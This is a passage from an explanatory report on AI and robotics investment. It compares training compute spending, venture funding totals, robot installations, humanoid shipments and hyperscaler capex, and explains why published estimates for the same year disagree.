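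MiniMax's share is the least certain. Its video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12%. The 12% is a lower limit, because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs.

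Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI's figures are now two years old. The study also leaves out wages. Still, the result is similar for companies of very different sizes, and even MiniMax, which spent the largest share on final runs, spent more than three-quarters of its research computing budget on other work.

### Venture funding and Anthropic's share sale

Laboratories pay for much of this research with investors' money. The funding tracker Crunchbase put venture funding for AI companies worldwide at a little over $200 billion in 2025 and about $240 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI raised about half of the 2026 amount in a single round, so the total depends heavily on a few deals.

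Anthropic then went public in November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This was the largest initial public offering on record, equal to about 40% of the venture funding that AI companies raised in 2025. It isn't venture funding, though, and a tracker that covers only private companies would leave it out. The money also doesn't count as AI spending yet, because Anthropic can keep it in the bank for years.

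Part of each sum will pay for computing already counted in another company's capex. MiniMax rents all of its research computing from cloud companies, and the $216 million for Z.ai consists of fees to outside suppliers, although Z.ai also owns some equipment. Adding any of that $357 million to a total that includes the cloud companies' servers would count the same computing twice. The same applies to whatever Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing. If Anthropic uses the proceeds to buy its own chips, that would be new capex, outside the hyperscalers' totals.

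The wages laboratories pay don't overlap with capex, so they are the clearest addition to the hardware totals. Buying another start-up's shares from its existing owners adds nothing to them, because it only changes who owns the company.

Cloud companies still earn much less from renting out AI computing than they spend on equipment. In August 2026 Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on rented computing designed for AI would almost double that year, to $42 billion. Amazon's cloud business alone spent more than that on capex in the third quarter. Cloud companies recover the cost of a chip over several years, and they use many chips for their own products.

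### Software in the national accounts

National statisticians treat software differently from company accountants. Statisticians count an asset as investment, tangible or not, if it helps to produce goods or services for more than a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013. To avoid double counting, it includes software development only under software.

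The BEA's software figures cover packaged programs, custom programs, and "own-account" software, which an organisation writes for itself. Nobody sells own-account software, so the BEA values it at what it cost to make. In principle, a laboratory that spends $20 on wages and $80 on rented computing to build a lasting model has invested $100, even though its own accounts may record the full amount as expenses.

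The cloud company's chips also count as investment, as does any machine that helps to make another asset. A crane, for example, counts when a builder buys it, and the cost of hiring it later becomes part of the value of a new building, which counts too. Statisticians correct for this overlap by subtracting depreciation, the value that the crane or the chips lose through age and use. Gross investment, the figure in most headlines, doesn't include that correction.

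The BEA may understate investment in models. It estimates own-account software mainly from the wages of programmers and similar staff, and adds other costs in proportion. This method suits a bank that writes its own payroll system, but an AI laboratory may spend far more on computing than on staff. Software subscriptions are generally a running cost for the business that pays for them, so much of what Gartner calls AI software spending isn't investment in the national accounts.

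The official US series combines AI with every other kind of software. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment was about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of the growth in output. The 92% overstates the contribution of this investment because it doesn't subtract imported equipment. In 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a revised international standard under which countries should identify AI separately within software, but most won't apply it until around 2030.

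## How much is being spent on robotics?

Robots are easier to count than AI software, because each one is a separate machine with a buyer and a delivery date. Spending on them is harder to measure, because the main statistics count machines and seldom include prices, and some of the largest companies developing robots don't publish their development costs.

### Industrial robots

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The number in use rose 9% to about 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

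| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

Nearly all of the growth came from China, which installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024. The worldwide total rose by about 60,000, from 542,000. The rest of the world installed roughly 247,000 robots in each of the two years.

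Some of these purchases only replaced old machines. IFR's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over 10 years* put the number of robots in use at 4,664,000 in 2024. Growth of 9% adds about 420,000 to that, but factories installed 600,000. About 180,000 must therefore have dropped out of the count, so on these figures around 30% of the robots bought in 2025 were replacements.

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest value of robot installations, $16.7 billion. The announcement doesn't give the year covered, but it is probably 2024, the newest year for which IFR had data when the announcement came out in January 2026. A year earlier, IFR's *TOP 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* (2025) gave $16.5 billion, which by the same reasoning is probably for 2023. Dividing $16.7 billion by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives an average price of about $31,000, near the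 bottom of VerWey's range of $20,000 to $150,000.

IFR's September 2026 announcement gives no value for the robots installed in 2025. At the 2024 average price they would have cost about $18.5 billion. The real amount may be lower, because nearly all the additional robots went to China. Chinese makers supply 55% of that market, and they may charge less than their Japanese and European competitors.

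These amounts leave out integration, which includes the gripper, safety fences, conveyors, programming and engineering. A common rule of thumb is that the finished installation costs two to three times as much as the robot. On that basis, factories spent $33 billion to $50 billion on robot installations in 2024 and $37 billion to $56 billion in 2025.

These ranges are rough because the rule of thumb is crude. Welding a car body, for example, requires far more equipment around the arm than stacking boxes does. The multiple may also be shrinking, since IFR says easier programming and integration are reducing the cost of deploying robots.

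### Service robots

Makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of an IFR announcement. Nearly half, 117,500, were for transport and logistics. Makers also sold 8,400 surgical robots and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines.

The true numbers are probably higher, because IFR surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale up their answers to represent the whole industry. The sample also changes every year, so IFR strongly discourages comparing different editions of its report.

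The number of machines is also a poor measure of spending, because a surgical robot can cost thousands of times as much as a robot vacuum cleaner. Companies' accounts are a better guide. *State of Robotics 2021-2025*, a report by F-Prime, an American venture capital firm that invests in robotics, lists the revenue of publicly traded robot makers for roughly the year to September 2025. The largest, the surgical-robot company Intuitive Surgical, had revenue of $9.6 billion. Two Chinese makers of cleaning robots had $2.8 billion and $2.5 billion.

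Those three companies took in almost $15 billion, nearly as much as the value of all the industrial robots installed in 2024. Some of that revenue isn't for robots. Intuitive Surgical, for example, earns most of its money from instruments, accessories and servicing. But the three companies are only part of the market, so customers may well spend as much on service robots as on industrial robots, excluding integration costs.

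Many customers rent service robots instead of buying them. According to the IFR announcement, renting is already the most common arrangement for transport and logistics robots in the United States. These payments, like those for rented data centres, usually don't appear in the customer's capex.

### Money raised by robotics companies

F-Prime also publishes a series on venture funding, based on deals recorded by the funding tracker PitchBook. It covers companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not in China or the rest of Asia. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

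| Segment | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-driving vehicles | 9.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| Robots for one industry, including defence | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| General-purpose robots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Sensors, parts and other enabling systems | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Total | 18.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

Funding for self-driving vehicles causes most of the swings in the total. It rose by $6.9 billion in 2024, when Alphabet's Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round. Funding across all segments grew by 3% in 2025, or by 43% if the Waymo round is excluded from the 2024 total.

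These segment figures are approximate. Another page of F-Prime's report lists funding for self-driving vehicles as $2.2 billion in 2023 and $1.3 billion in 2025, both higher than the amounts in the table, and the report does not explain the difference.

Defence and general-purpose robots were the two main sources of growth after 2023. Funding for defence robotics rose from $1.0 billion in 2023 to $3.3 billion in 2024 and $6.3 billion in 2025, when one company raised $2.5 billion. Much of this defence money pays for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Funding for logistics robots fell from $1.8 billion in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2025.

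To count robots separately from cars and drones, we have to subtract both self-driving vehicles and defence from F-Prime's total. This removes too much, because some defence robots aren't drones, but F-Prime doesn't divide the defence segment further. The remainder is $6.0 billion in 2023, $8.2 billion in 2024 and $13.2 billion in 2025. It grew by 61% in 2025, while F-Prime's full total barely changed.

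Most of that growth came from general-purpose robots, which in F-Prime's series means humanoids and robot foundation models. Funding for them tripled to $6.1 billion in 2025. About $5.8 billion of it went to thirteen companies that each raised at least $100 million, two of which together raised $2.5 billion.

Large rounds dominate the rest of the series too. In 2023 investors made ten investments of more than $150 million, worth a total of $3.6 billion. In 2025 they made 29, worth $13.5 billion, or two-thirds of the year's total. Total funding in rounds of under $50 million has stayed roughly flat since 2021, so the record total doesn't mean a typical robotics start-up finds it easier to raise money.

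Funding jumped again in 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion early in the year at a valuation of $126 billion, according to F-Prime. That round alone equals nearly 80% of the total the series recorded for 2025.

*Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime now projects $60.7 billion in robotics funding for the whole of 2026. The firm had already recorded $50.7 billion by the end of September. It projects $9.9 billion for the last three months, well below the average of $16.9 billion a quarter up to then.

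Waymo accounts for almost a third of the $50.7 billion. The other $34.7 billion is far more than the $22.1 billion that F-Prime's new report gives for all of 2025. The firm's older report gave $20.4 billion for that year, and the new figure is probably higher because PitchBook recorded some deals late.

Some other large rounds went to companies closer to robotics in the ordinary sense. NEURA Robotics, a German robot maker, and Skild AI, an American developer of robot foundation models, each raised $1.4 billion. Physical Intelligence, which also builds robot foundation models, raised $1 billion.

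Faisal describes the projection as global, but it probably leaves out China, as F-Prime's older series does, because the article's totals for 2022 to 2024 are identical to those in that series. This matters because Chinese companies also raise large sums. For example, Digua Robotics raised $400 million in November 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

Valuations have risen much faster than the money raised. F-Prime estimates that private robotics companies worth at least $1 billion each had a combined value of $233 billion in 2025, up from $124 billion in 2024. The $109 billion increase is more than five times what investors paid in during 2025.

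Companies may also fail after spending what they raised. F-Prime lists a dozen shutdowns, bankruptcies and similar failures in 2025, several of them in agriculture. One of these companies had raised more than $300 million, which remains in the totals for earlier years.

### Spending inside large companies

Figures for venture funding and robot sales both leave out what large companies spend on developing their own robots. Tesla is converting production lines at its car factory in Fremont, California, to build a humanoid called Optimus, and is aiming for a million a year, according to F-Prime. Tesla pays for this out of its own budget, so there is no deal for funding trackers to record. IFR won't count any of the robots until Tesla delivers them, and even then may not count them as industrial robots.

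HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has built a robot foundation model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and already runs it on 500 robots. The carmaker Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, whose humanoid, Atlas, is going into production. F-Prime reports that Boston Dynamics has committed its 2026 deployments to Hyundai and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

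F-Prime and HumanoidMegaHub don't give costs for any of these projects. Tesla and Amazon include robotics spending in their published totals for research and capital expenditure but don't report it separately. Part of the cost of Amazon's model is probably already counted in the AI totals as data-centre capital expenditure.

Some companies do announce an amount. According to HumanoidMegaHub, Schaeffler, a German car parts maker, plans to invest €400 million in humanoids while cutting 3,460 jobs. It may spend the money over several years.

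The prices of large acquisitions are usually public, but they can be misleading. In October 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to buy the robotics division of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.375 billion. According to ABB, the division had about 7,000 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024. The price was about a third of the value of all the industrial robots installed that year.

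In November 2026, ABB confirmed that Chinese regulators had prohibited SoftBank's purchase, according to *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (Wessling, 2026). The Financial Times, which first reported the decision, wrote that the authorities were worried about robotics data leaving China and being used to train AI models.

Even a completed purchase would only have changed who owned the business. New investment would have begun only if SoftBank had then expanded it.

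### State money in China

Government spending is even harder to measure. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Such a plan sets priorities, but how much the state eventually spends depends on many separate decisions by ministries, cities and public funds.

State money can reach a robot maker in several ways, and the route affects which statistics include it. If a public fund buys shares, the deal appears in venture totals that cover China. HumanoidMegaHub, for example, lists China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Fund among the investors it follows. If a city buys robots for a public training centre, the purchase appears in sales figures as an ordinary order. Subsidies and cheap land may not appear in either set of figures.

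An estimate of Chinese state spending would overlap with both venture funding and robot sales, so adding it to them would count some of the money twice. Leaving it out would miss the subsidies. F-Prime's series avoids the overlap only because it excludes China.

### How many humanoid robots are companies selling?

Market-research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Omdia put the number at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted 16,000. IDC counted about 18,000, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

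Omdia credits the largest maker, the Chinese company AgiBot, with 5,168 robots, and IDC credits it with about 5,200. The gap of about 5,000 between their totals must therefore come from other companies, or from machines that only one of the two firms counts as humanoid.

IFR's figure for 2025 is much lower, at about 7,000 humanoids. It covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial work other than research and entertainment. Many of the humanoids in the larger counts are small models sold to universities and event organisers.

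Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) that they shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total to over 38,000. Third-quarter shipments were about equal to the number Counterpoint had counted for the whole of 2025.

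Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary even more widely than those for 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a count of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The alliance's figure and Counterpoint's worldwide total can't both be correct unless the two organizations define a humanoid differently.

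Few of these robots work in factories. Entertainment, education, research and data collection together accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese report on Counterpoint's study (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Another 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots, whereas factories install more than 600,000 industrial robots a year.

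### What humanoids cost and how much they bring in

IDC put worldwide revenue from humanoids at about $440 million in 2025, CGTN reports. Dividing that by 18,000 robots gives roughly $24,000 per robot. Using Omdia's lower count of 13,000 would raise the average to only about $34,000.

Prices vary widely around the average. UBTECH, a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan ($118 million), or about $109,000 each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. If IDC's totals include all of UBTECH's sales, the other 17,000 or so humanoids sold for an average of about $19,000.

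UBTECH's sales also suggest that IDC's and IFR's figures for full-size models don't match. IDC attributes 41.6% of humanoid revenue to these models, or about $183 million. Subtracting UBTECH's $118 million would leave $65 million for all the other makers. If they sold the remaining 5,900 or so full-size robots in IFR's count, they received only about $11,000 for each, a tenth of UBTECH's price. That is hard to believe, so IDC and IFR probably define "full-size" differently. IDC may put large humanoids on wheels in another category.

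Revenue for 2026 has to be estimated. At IDC's average price for 2025, the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would have brought in about $930 million. If the average price fell by a third as makers increased production, revenue would have been about $620 million.

The average price could also have risen, because some makers are selling more large industrial models. UBTECH now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, up from its earlier guidance of 2,000 to 3,000, 杨 reports. At $109,000 each, 5,000 robots would bring in $545 million, more than IDC's estimate for the whole industry in 2025. The company may ship fewer, and large orders often come with discounts.

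Humanoid sales are still small compared with investment in the companies that develop them. General-purpose robotics companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel raised $6.1 billion in 2025, about 14 times what customers worldwide spent on humanoids that year. The total includes some funding for developers of models that can also control other kinds of robots, but excludes all investment in Chinese companies, which sell most of the world's humanoids.

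## Why do estimates for the same year disagree?

F-Prime's $20.4 billion is one of several published totals for robotics funding in 2025, and the highest is twice as large. Much of the difference comes from which countries, companies and transactions each tracker counts. Some of it remains unexplained because the trackers don't publish full lists of the deals behind their totals.

### Five totals for robotics funding in 2025

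F-Prime takes its deals from PitchBook's database, yet PitchBook's own total is higher. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) gives $27.6 billion raised in 1,009 deals. *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026), a newsletter series on robotics start-ups, puts the total at about $35 billion. The highest figure, $40.7 billion, appeared in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and *How AI Took Over 2025 VC* (AI Info Trend) attributes it to the funding tracker CB Insights.

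Crunchbase's count is much lower. It had recorded just over $6 billion with about five months of 2025 left, according to OODA Loop's *Robotics Startup Funding Rises* (2025). It recorded $4.3 billion for the third quarter, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. July falls in both periods. If the fourth quarter matched the third, Crunchbase's total for the year would be about $13 billion to $15 billion, depending on how much was raised in July.

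| Tracker | Total for 2025 | Countries | Self-driving vehicles | Drones and defence | Medical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | $20.4 billion, later $22.1 billion | Americas, Europe, Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PitchBook | $27.6 billion | Worldwide | No segment for robotaxis | Yes | Yes |
| Keay | About $35 billion | Worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CB Insights | $40.7 billion | Worldwide | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
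| Crunchbase | $13–15 billion (estimate) | Worldwide | Some | Apparently separate | Yes |

The last three rows are based mainly on the companies that each tracker names. For example, Keay (2026) lists funding for the self-driving companies Nuro and Applied Intuition in June 2026 and a $600 million round for drone delivery in January 2026. CB Insights' *The State of AI Report* lists rounds by the defence companies Anduril, Helsing and Saronic and the self-driving companies Applied Intuition and Neolix among its top robotics rounds of 2025.

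A tracker's minimum deal size makes almost no difference to its total. F-Prime and PitchBook state no minimum for their totals. In one chart F-Prime drops every round of less than $2.5 million, and its 2025 total falls only from $20.4 billion to $20.3 billion. Keay has no amount for about a third of the entries, but expects most of those rounds to be small.

Acquisitions matter more, and F-Prime and PitchBook both exclude them from their funding totals. F-Prime lists three acquisitions in 2025 worth a combined $5.6 billion, which would have raised its total to $26 billion. The treatment of loans is harder to check. PitchBook describes its 1,009 transactions as venture deals, but Javaheri doesn't explain how PitchBook treats a round that combines shares with debt. Keay and CB Insights don't specify this alongside their totals either.

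### Why F-Prime and PitchBook differ

PitchBook estimates that robotics funding doubled in 2025, from $13.7 billion to $27.7 billion (Javaheri's table rounds the total up slightly), while F-Prime estimates that it grew by 3%. Most of the difference comes from self-driving vehicles. F-Prime covers fewer countries than PitchBook, but its 2024 total was higher because it included Waymo's $5.6 billion round, which PitchBook almost certainly left out.

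Removing self-driving vehicles from F-Prime's series makes the two easier to compare. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | F-Prime without self-driving vehicles | PitchBook | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 19.5 | 27.7 | 8.2 |

On this basis, F-Prime's series grew by 70% in 2025, much closer to PitchBook's 102%. Companies in Asia should account for most of the remaining gap. Until 2024 the gap was small enough for them to explain it, but it then almost quadrupled.

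Chinese start-ups did raise more in 2025. Four of them (Galbot, Juxie Intelligent, Robotera and Zelos Tech) appear among PitchBook's largest deals of the fourth quarter and together raised $822 million. At that rate, Chinese deals of this size would total $3.3 billion over a year. Smaller Chinese deals would add to this, but probably not enough to reach $8.2 billion.

The segment figures suggest where the rest of the gap might be. Both firms put logistics robots at $1.2 billion. For defence, PitchBook has $8.0 billion and F-Prime $6.3 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion of the gap in other segments. The most likely place is consumer robotics, where PitchBook counts $5.3 billion and F-Prime less than $0.5 billion. All but $231 million of PitchBook's consumer total came before the fourth quarter. PitchBook's total for all robotics also jumped to $11.9 billion in the second quarter, about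 twice as much as in either of the next two quarters.

One or two very large consumer deals could therefore explain much of the gap, but the segment figures can't confirm this because PitchBook and F-Prime classify makers of humanoids differently. PitchBook has no segment for humanoids, so it must spread their makers across its other segments, perhaps including consumer robots, while F-Prime puts them under general-purpose robotics.

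### The higher and lower counts

Keay's total is $7.3 billion above PitchBook's. Self-driving companies account for some of the difference, though F-Prime found only about $1 billion of funding for them in the Americas, Europe and Israel in 2025. The rest seems to come from Keay counting more deals throughout the year. Keay (2025) counted $2.2 billion in October and expected November to be better, and the December total was $2.7 billion. If November did beat October, the fourth quarter came to more than $7.1 billion, against PitchBook's $5.8 billion, and no single giant round explains the gap.

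CB Insights' robotics estimate seems to depend more on how it defines a robotics company than on how many deals are in its database. It counted $469.3 billion of total venture funding in 2025, less than the $512 billion or more in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025*. But robotics made up 8.7% of CB Insights' total and only 5.5% of PitchBook's. Applying PitchBook's share to CB Insights' total would give about $26 billion for robotics instead of $40.7 billion.

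The other $15 billion, which is most of the difference between PitchBook and CB Insights, remains unexplained. A tracker's total would be far higher if it classed Prometheus, an American start-up that applies AI to manufacturing, as a robotics company. KPMG reports that Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in the fourth quarter, more than PitchBook counted for all of robotics in those three months. CB Insights probably didn't count it, because it doesn't name Prometheus among its top robotics rounds, where it would have been one of the largest.

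A better explanation for Crunchbase's lower figure, at least in part, is that Crunchbase seems to count Anduril under defence technology and not under robotics. Crunchbase also publishes a total for defence technology, which TechRound gives as $8.5 billion for 2025. That total includes Anduril's $2.5 billion round, along with rounds raised by Helsing and Saronic. If Crunchbase had also counted Anduril's round under robotics, it would have made up a large part of the roughly $6 billion recorded there by the summer. But OODA Loop describes the largest recipients as companies in surgical robotics, operating systems and manufacturing automation.

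Without defence, PitchBook's total is $19.7 billion, still $5 billion to $7 billion above the estimate for Crunchbase. Most of the disagreement is in the first half of the year. PitchBook recorded $15.9 billion by the end of June, of which at most $6.3 billion was for defence. That leaves at least $9.6 billion, while Crunchbase had found just over $6 billion a month later. For the third quarter, PitchBook has $5.9 billion and Crunchbase $4.3 billion. Defence could explain that gap, which is about the size of PitchBook's defence funding in the following quarter.

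New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the robotics market?* (2026) gives a much smaller total for 2025, $1.46 billion from 26 deals. The same company's *Robotics Startup Funding 2025-2026*, which covers a slightly later period, leaves out consumer robots, rounds under $300,000 and debt-only rounds, and includes only companies where robotics is more than 80% of the business.

The 80% rule addresses a weakness in the larger totals. Trackers classify whole companies, so all the money a company raises counts as robotics even if the company spends little of it on robots. PitchBook, for example, includes $391 million for Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defence parts. But strict rules can't fully explain New Market Pitch's low total. F-Prime lists 29 companies outside self-driving that each raised at least $100 million in 2025, which is more than the number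 of deals of any size that New Market Pitch counted. New Market Pitch must have missed many deals that met its own rules.

### Revisions and mistakes

Totals also change after publication. F-Prime's *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025) projected $20.9 billion for the year by assuming that the pace up to August would continue. The first full-year figure was slightly lower, but F-Prime later raised it by 8%. Crunchbase's total for all venture funding in 2025 also rose, from $425 billion to the $440 billion given in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). The newest year is usually the least complete, so comparing it with older, fully revised years understates growth.

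Some differences come from errors. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that defence accounted for 63% of the robotics investment in F-Prime's October report. F-Prime projected $13.2 billion for robots built for a specific industry, which is 63% of the $20.9 billion total, so the article seems to have counted that whole segment as defence. In F-Prime's full-year figures, defence is 31%. The article also attributes the high share partly to the $4.1 billion acquisition of BlueHalo, but F-Prime excludes acquisitions from its funding total.

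### Humanoids with and without robot models

Estimates of humanoid funding in 2025 include about $3 billion and $6.1 billion. The larger figure comes from F-Prime and also counts funding for developers of robot foundation models. Of the thirteen companies in this category that raised at least $100 million, F-Prime labels six as humanoid makers and seven as model developers. It doesn't publish separate totals for the two groups.

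HumanoidIntel's *Humanoid Robotics Funding 2025 Recap* supports the smaller number, though an anonymous website is weak evidence. It counts $4.2 billion for humanoid companies, with $2.2 billion going to American, $0.4 billion to European and $1.6 billion to Chinese companies. Excluding China, as F-Prime does, leaves $2.6 billion. If that is roughly right, more than half of F-Prime's $6.1 billion went to companies that build models.

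The division is by company, so it doesn't separate money for robot bodies from money for AI. A humanoid maker that trains its own models is counted entirely under humanoids. The estimates also depend on when they were published. F-Prime's October report projected only $4.9 billion for the group, because some of the year's money arrived after August.

### "Physical AI" in 2026

The widest gap is in figures for the first half of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026) gives $47.4 billion of venture funding for "physical AI", while Crunchbase reported $18.8 billion for robotics by June.

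Waymo's $16 billion round accounts for more than half of the $28.6 billion difference. AsiaAI.FYI includes self-driving vehicles, but Crunchbase seems to leave Waymo out of robotics. Institutional Investor, which relies on Crunchbase's data, names the humanoid maker Figure as the most valuable robotics company, at $39 billion, although Waymo is valued at $126 billion. The other $12.6 billion probably comes from aerospace, industrial automation and other self-driving companies, all of which AsiaAI.FYI counts.

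Crunchbase's worldwide robotics total probably leaves out some Chinese funding, either because Crunchbase missed some rounds or because it puts some of the companies in another category. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (July 2026) reports nearly $14 billion for Chinese companies alone, almost three-quarters of Crunchbase's total. If the two figures cover the same six months, less than $5 billion would remain for the rest of the world. That is too little, since NEURA, Skild AI and Physical Intelligence raised $3.8 billion between them by the end of September.

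Other counts of physical AI follow different rules. ION Analytics reports $24.2 billion for North America in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure includes acquisitions as well as funding. Mind the Bridge's *Physical AI* (2025), produced with Crunchbase, includes Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and Meta's investment in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Most people wouldn't consider either a robotics company. Figures for physical AI are therefore unsuitable for measuring investment in robotics unless the publisher lists the largest deals, so that readers can remove the ones that don't belong.

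### Four, five or nine hyperscalers

Company accounts are more reliable than funding databases, but totals for AI capex still vary. The simplest reason is that they cover different numbers of companies. For 2025, Bloomberg's total for four companies is $359 billion, TrendForce's for nine is about $465 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh's for five falls in between. The highest total is about 30% above the lowest, and someone comparing the two could mistake that gap for growth.

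Leases are a less visible cause of disagreement. Capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta grew 84% in the third quarter of 2026 according to Fitzgerald's figures, but 108% according to another count. Working back from Fitzgerald's growth rates gives each company's spending a year earlier and shows where the difference could arise.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
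|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $36.1 billion | $78.7 billion | 118% |
| Alphabet | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion | 114% |
| Meta | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | 80% |
| These three together | $79.5 billion | $165.0 billion | 108% |
| Microsoft | $34.8 billion | $45.2 billion | 30% |
| All four | $114.3 billion | $210.2 billion | 84% |

Amazon's leases hardly affect the result. Without them, growth for the four companies is about 85%.

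Microsoft's accounts matter much more. The other three companies' combined capex grew 108%, so the total for all four can have grown 108% only if Microsoft's capex also roughly doubled. It could have doubled if only cash payments are counted. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes finance leases, so its cash payments were probably no higher than that. If they grew 108%, they were at most about $22 billion a year earlier, when its capex including leases was $34.8 billion. At least $13 billion of that $34.8 billion would then have been leases or equipment that Microsoft had not yet paid for.

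This is plausible, because finance leases have since become a smaller part of Microsoft's capex. But leaving Microsoft out entirely would also give 108%, so the percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

If leases are the cause, both growth rates are correct. Cash capex measures the money that left the companies' accounts, while capex with finance leases better reflects how many buildings and servers they gained. When a company switches from leasing to buying, its cash capex jumps even if it adds the same amount of equipment as before.

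### Which twelve months?

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year, but Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 therefore began in July 2025, and Oracle's in June 2025. A table that uses each company's own "2026" combines periods that start up to seven months apart.

When spending grows this fast, a few months make a large difference. Amazon's capex was $128.3 billion in calendar 2025 and $169.0 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. If Amazon's financial year ended in June, as Microsoft's does, it would report the second figure, which is 32% higher. Analysts can largely avoid this problem by adding up the same four quarters for each company. Oracle's quarters end a month before the others', but that matters much less.

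### Data centres that a company only partly owns

One building can appear in several investment totals or in none, depending on how its owners account for it. Meta's two projects in Louisiana and Texas, for example, are expected to cost $41 billion. If Meta recorded only its 20% share, its capex would include about $8 billion. If it treated the projects as separate businesses in which it holds shares, its capex might include none of the cost. If it combined them fully with its own accounts, its capex would include the whole $41 billion, which is more than Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026.

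The timing also differs. A worldwide estimate of data-centre construction counts the buildings during construction. Meta's leases begin in 2028 and 2029, so if they qualify as finance leases, the buildings could enter its capex including leases two or three years later. If they are operating leases, the buildings never enter its capex.

### A checklist for reading an investment figure

- **Type of money:** Is it funding, capex, sales or a valuation? Does it include acquisitions or loans?
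- **Companies and countries:** For robotics, look first for self-driving vehicles, defence and China. For AI, find the list of hyperscalers.
- **Largest deal:** How much of the total, and of its growth, disappears without it?
- **Leases:** Does capex include finance leases, and does the figure for the previous year follow the same rule?
- **Period:** Do all the companies' figures cover the same twelve months?
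- **Shared projects:** Who pays for data centres that the company rents or partly owns, and does another total already include them?
- **Date and status:** Is the figure an outcome, company guidance or a projection, and has the publisher revised it since?
- **Original source:** Does the original publisher define the figure in the same way as the article that quotes it?

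## How much larger is AI investment than robotics investment?

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard. That is about 25 times IFR's figure of $16.7 billion for the value of a year's industrial robot installations. The ratio overstates the gap, because the robot figure is probably for 2024 and leaves out integration costs, while the capital expenditure figure includes the buildings and cooling around the chips.

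### Equipment

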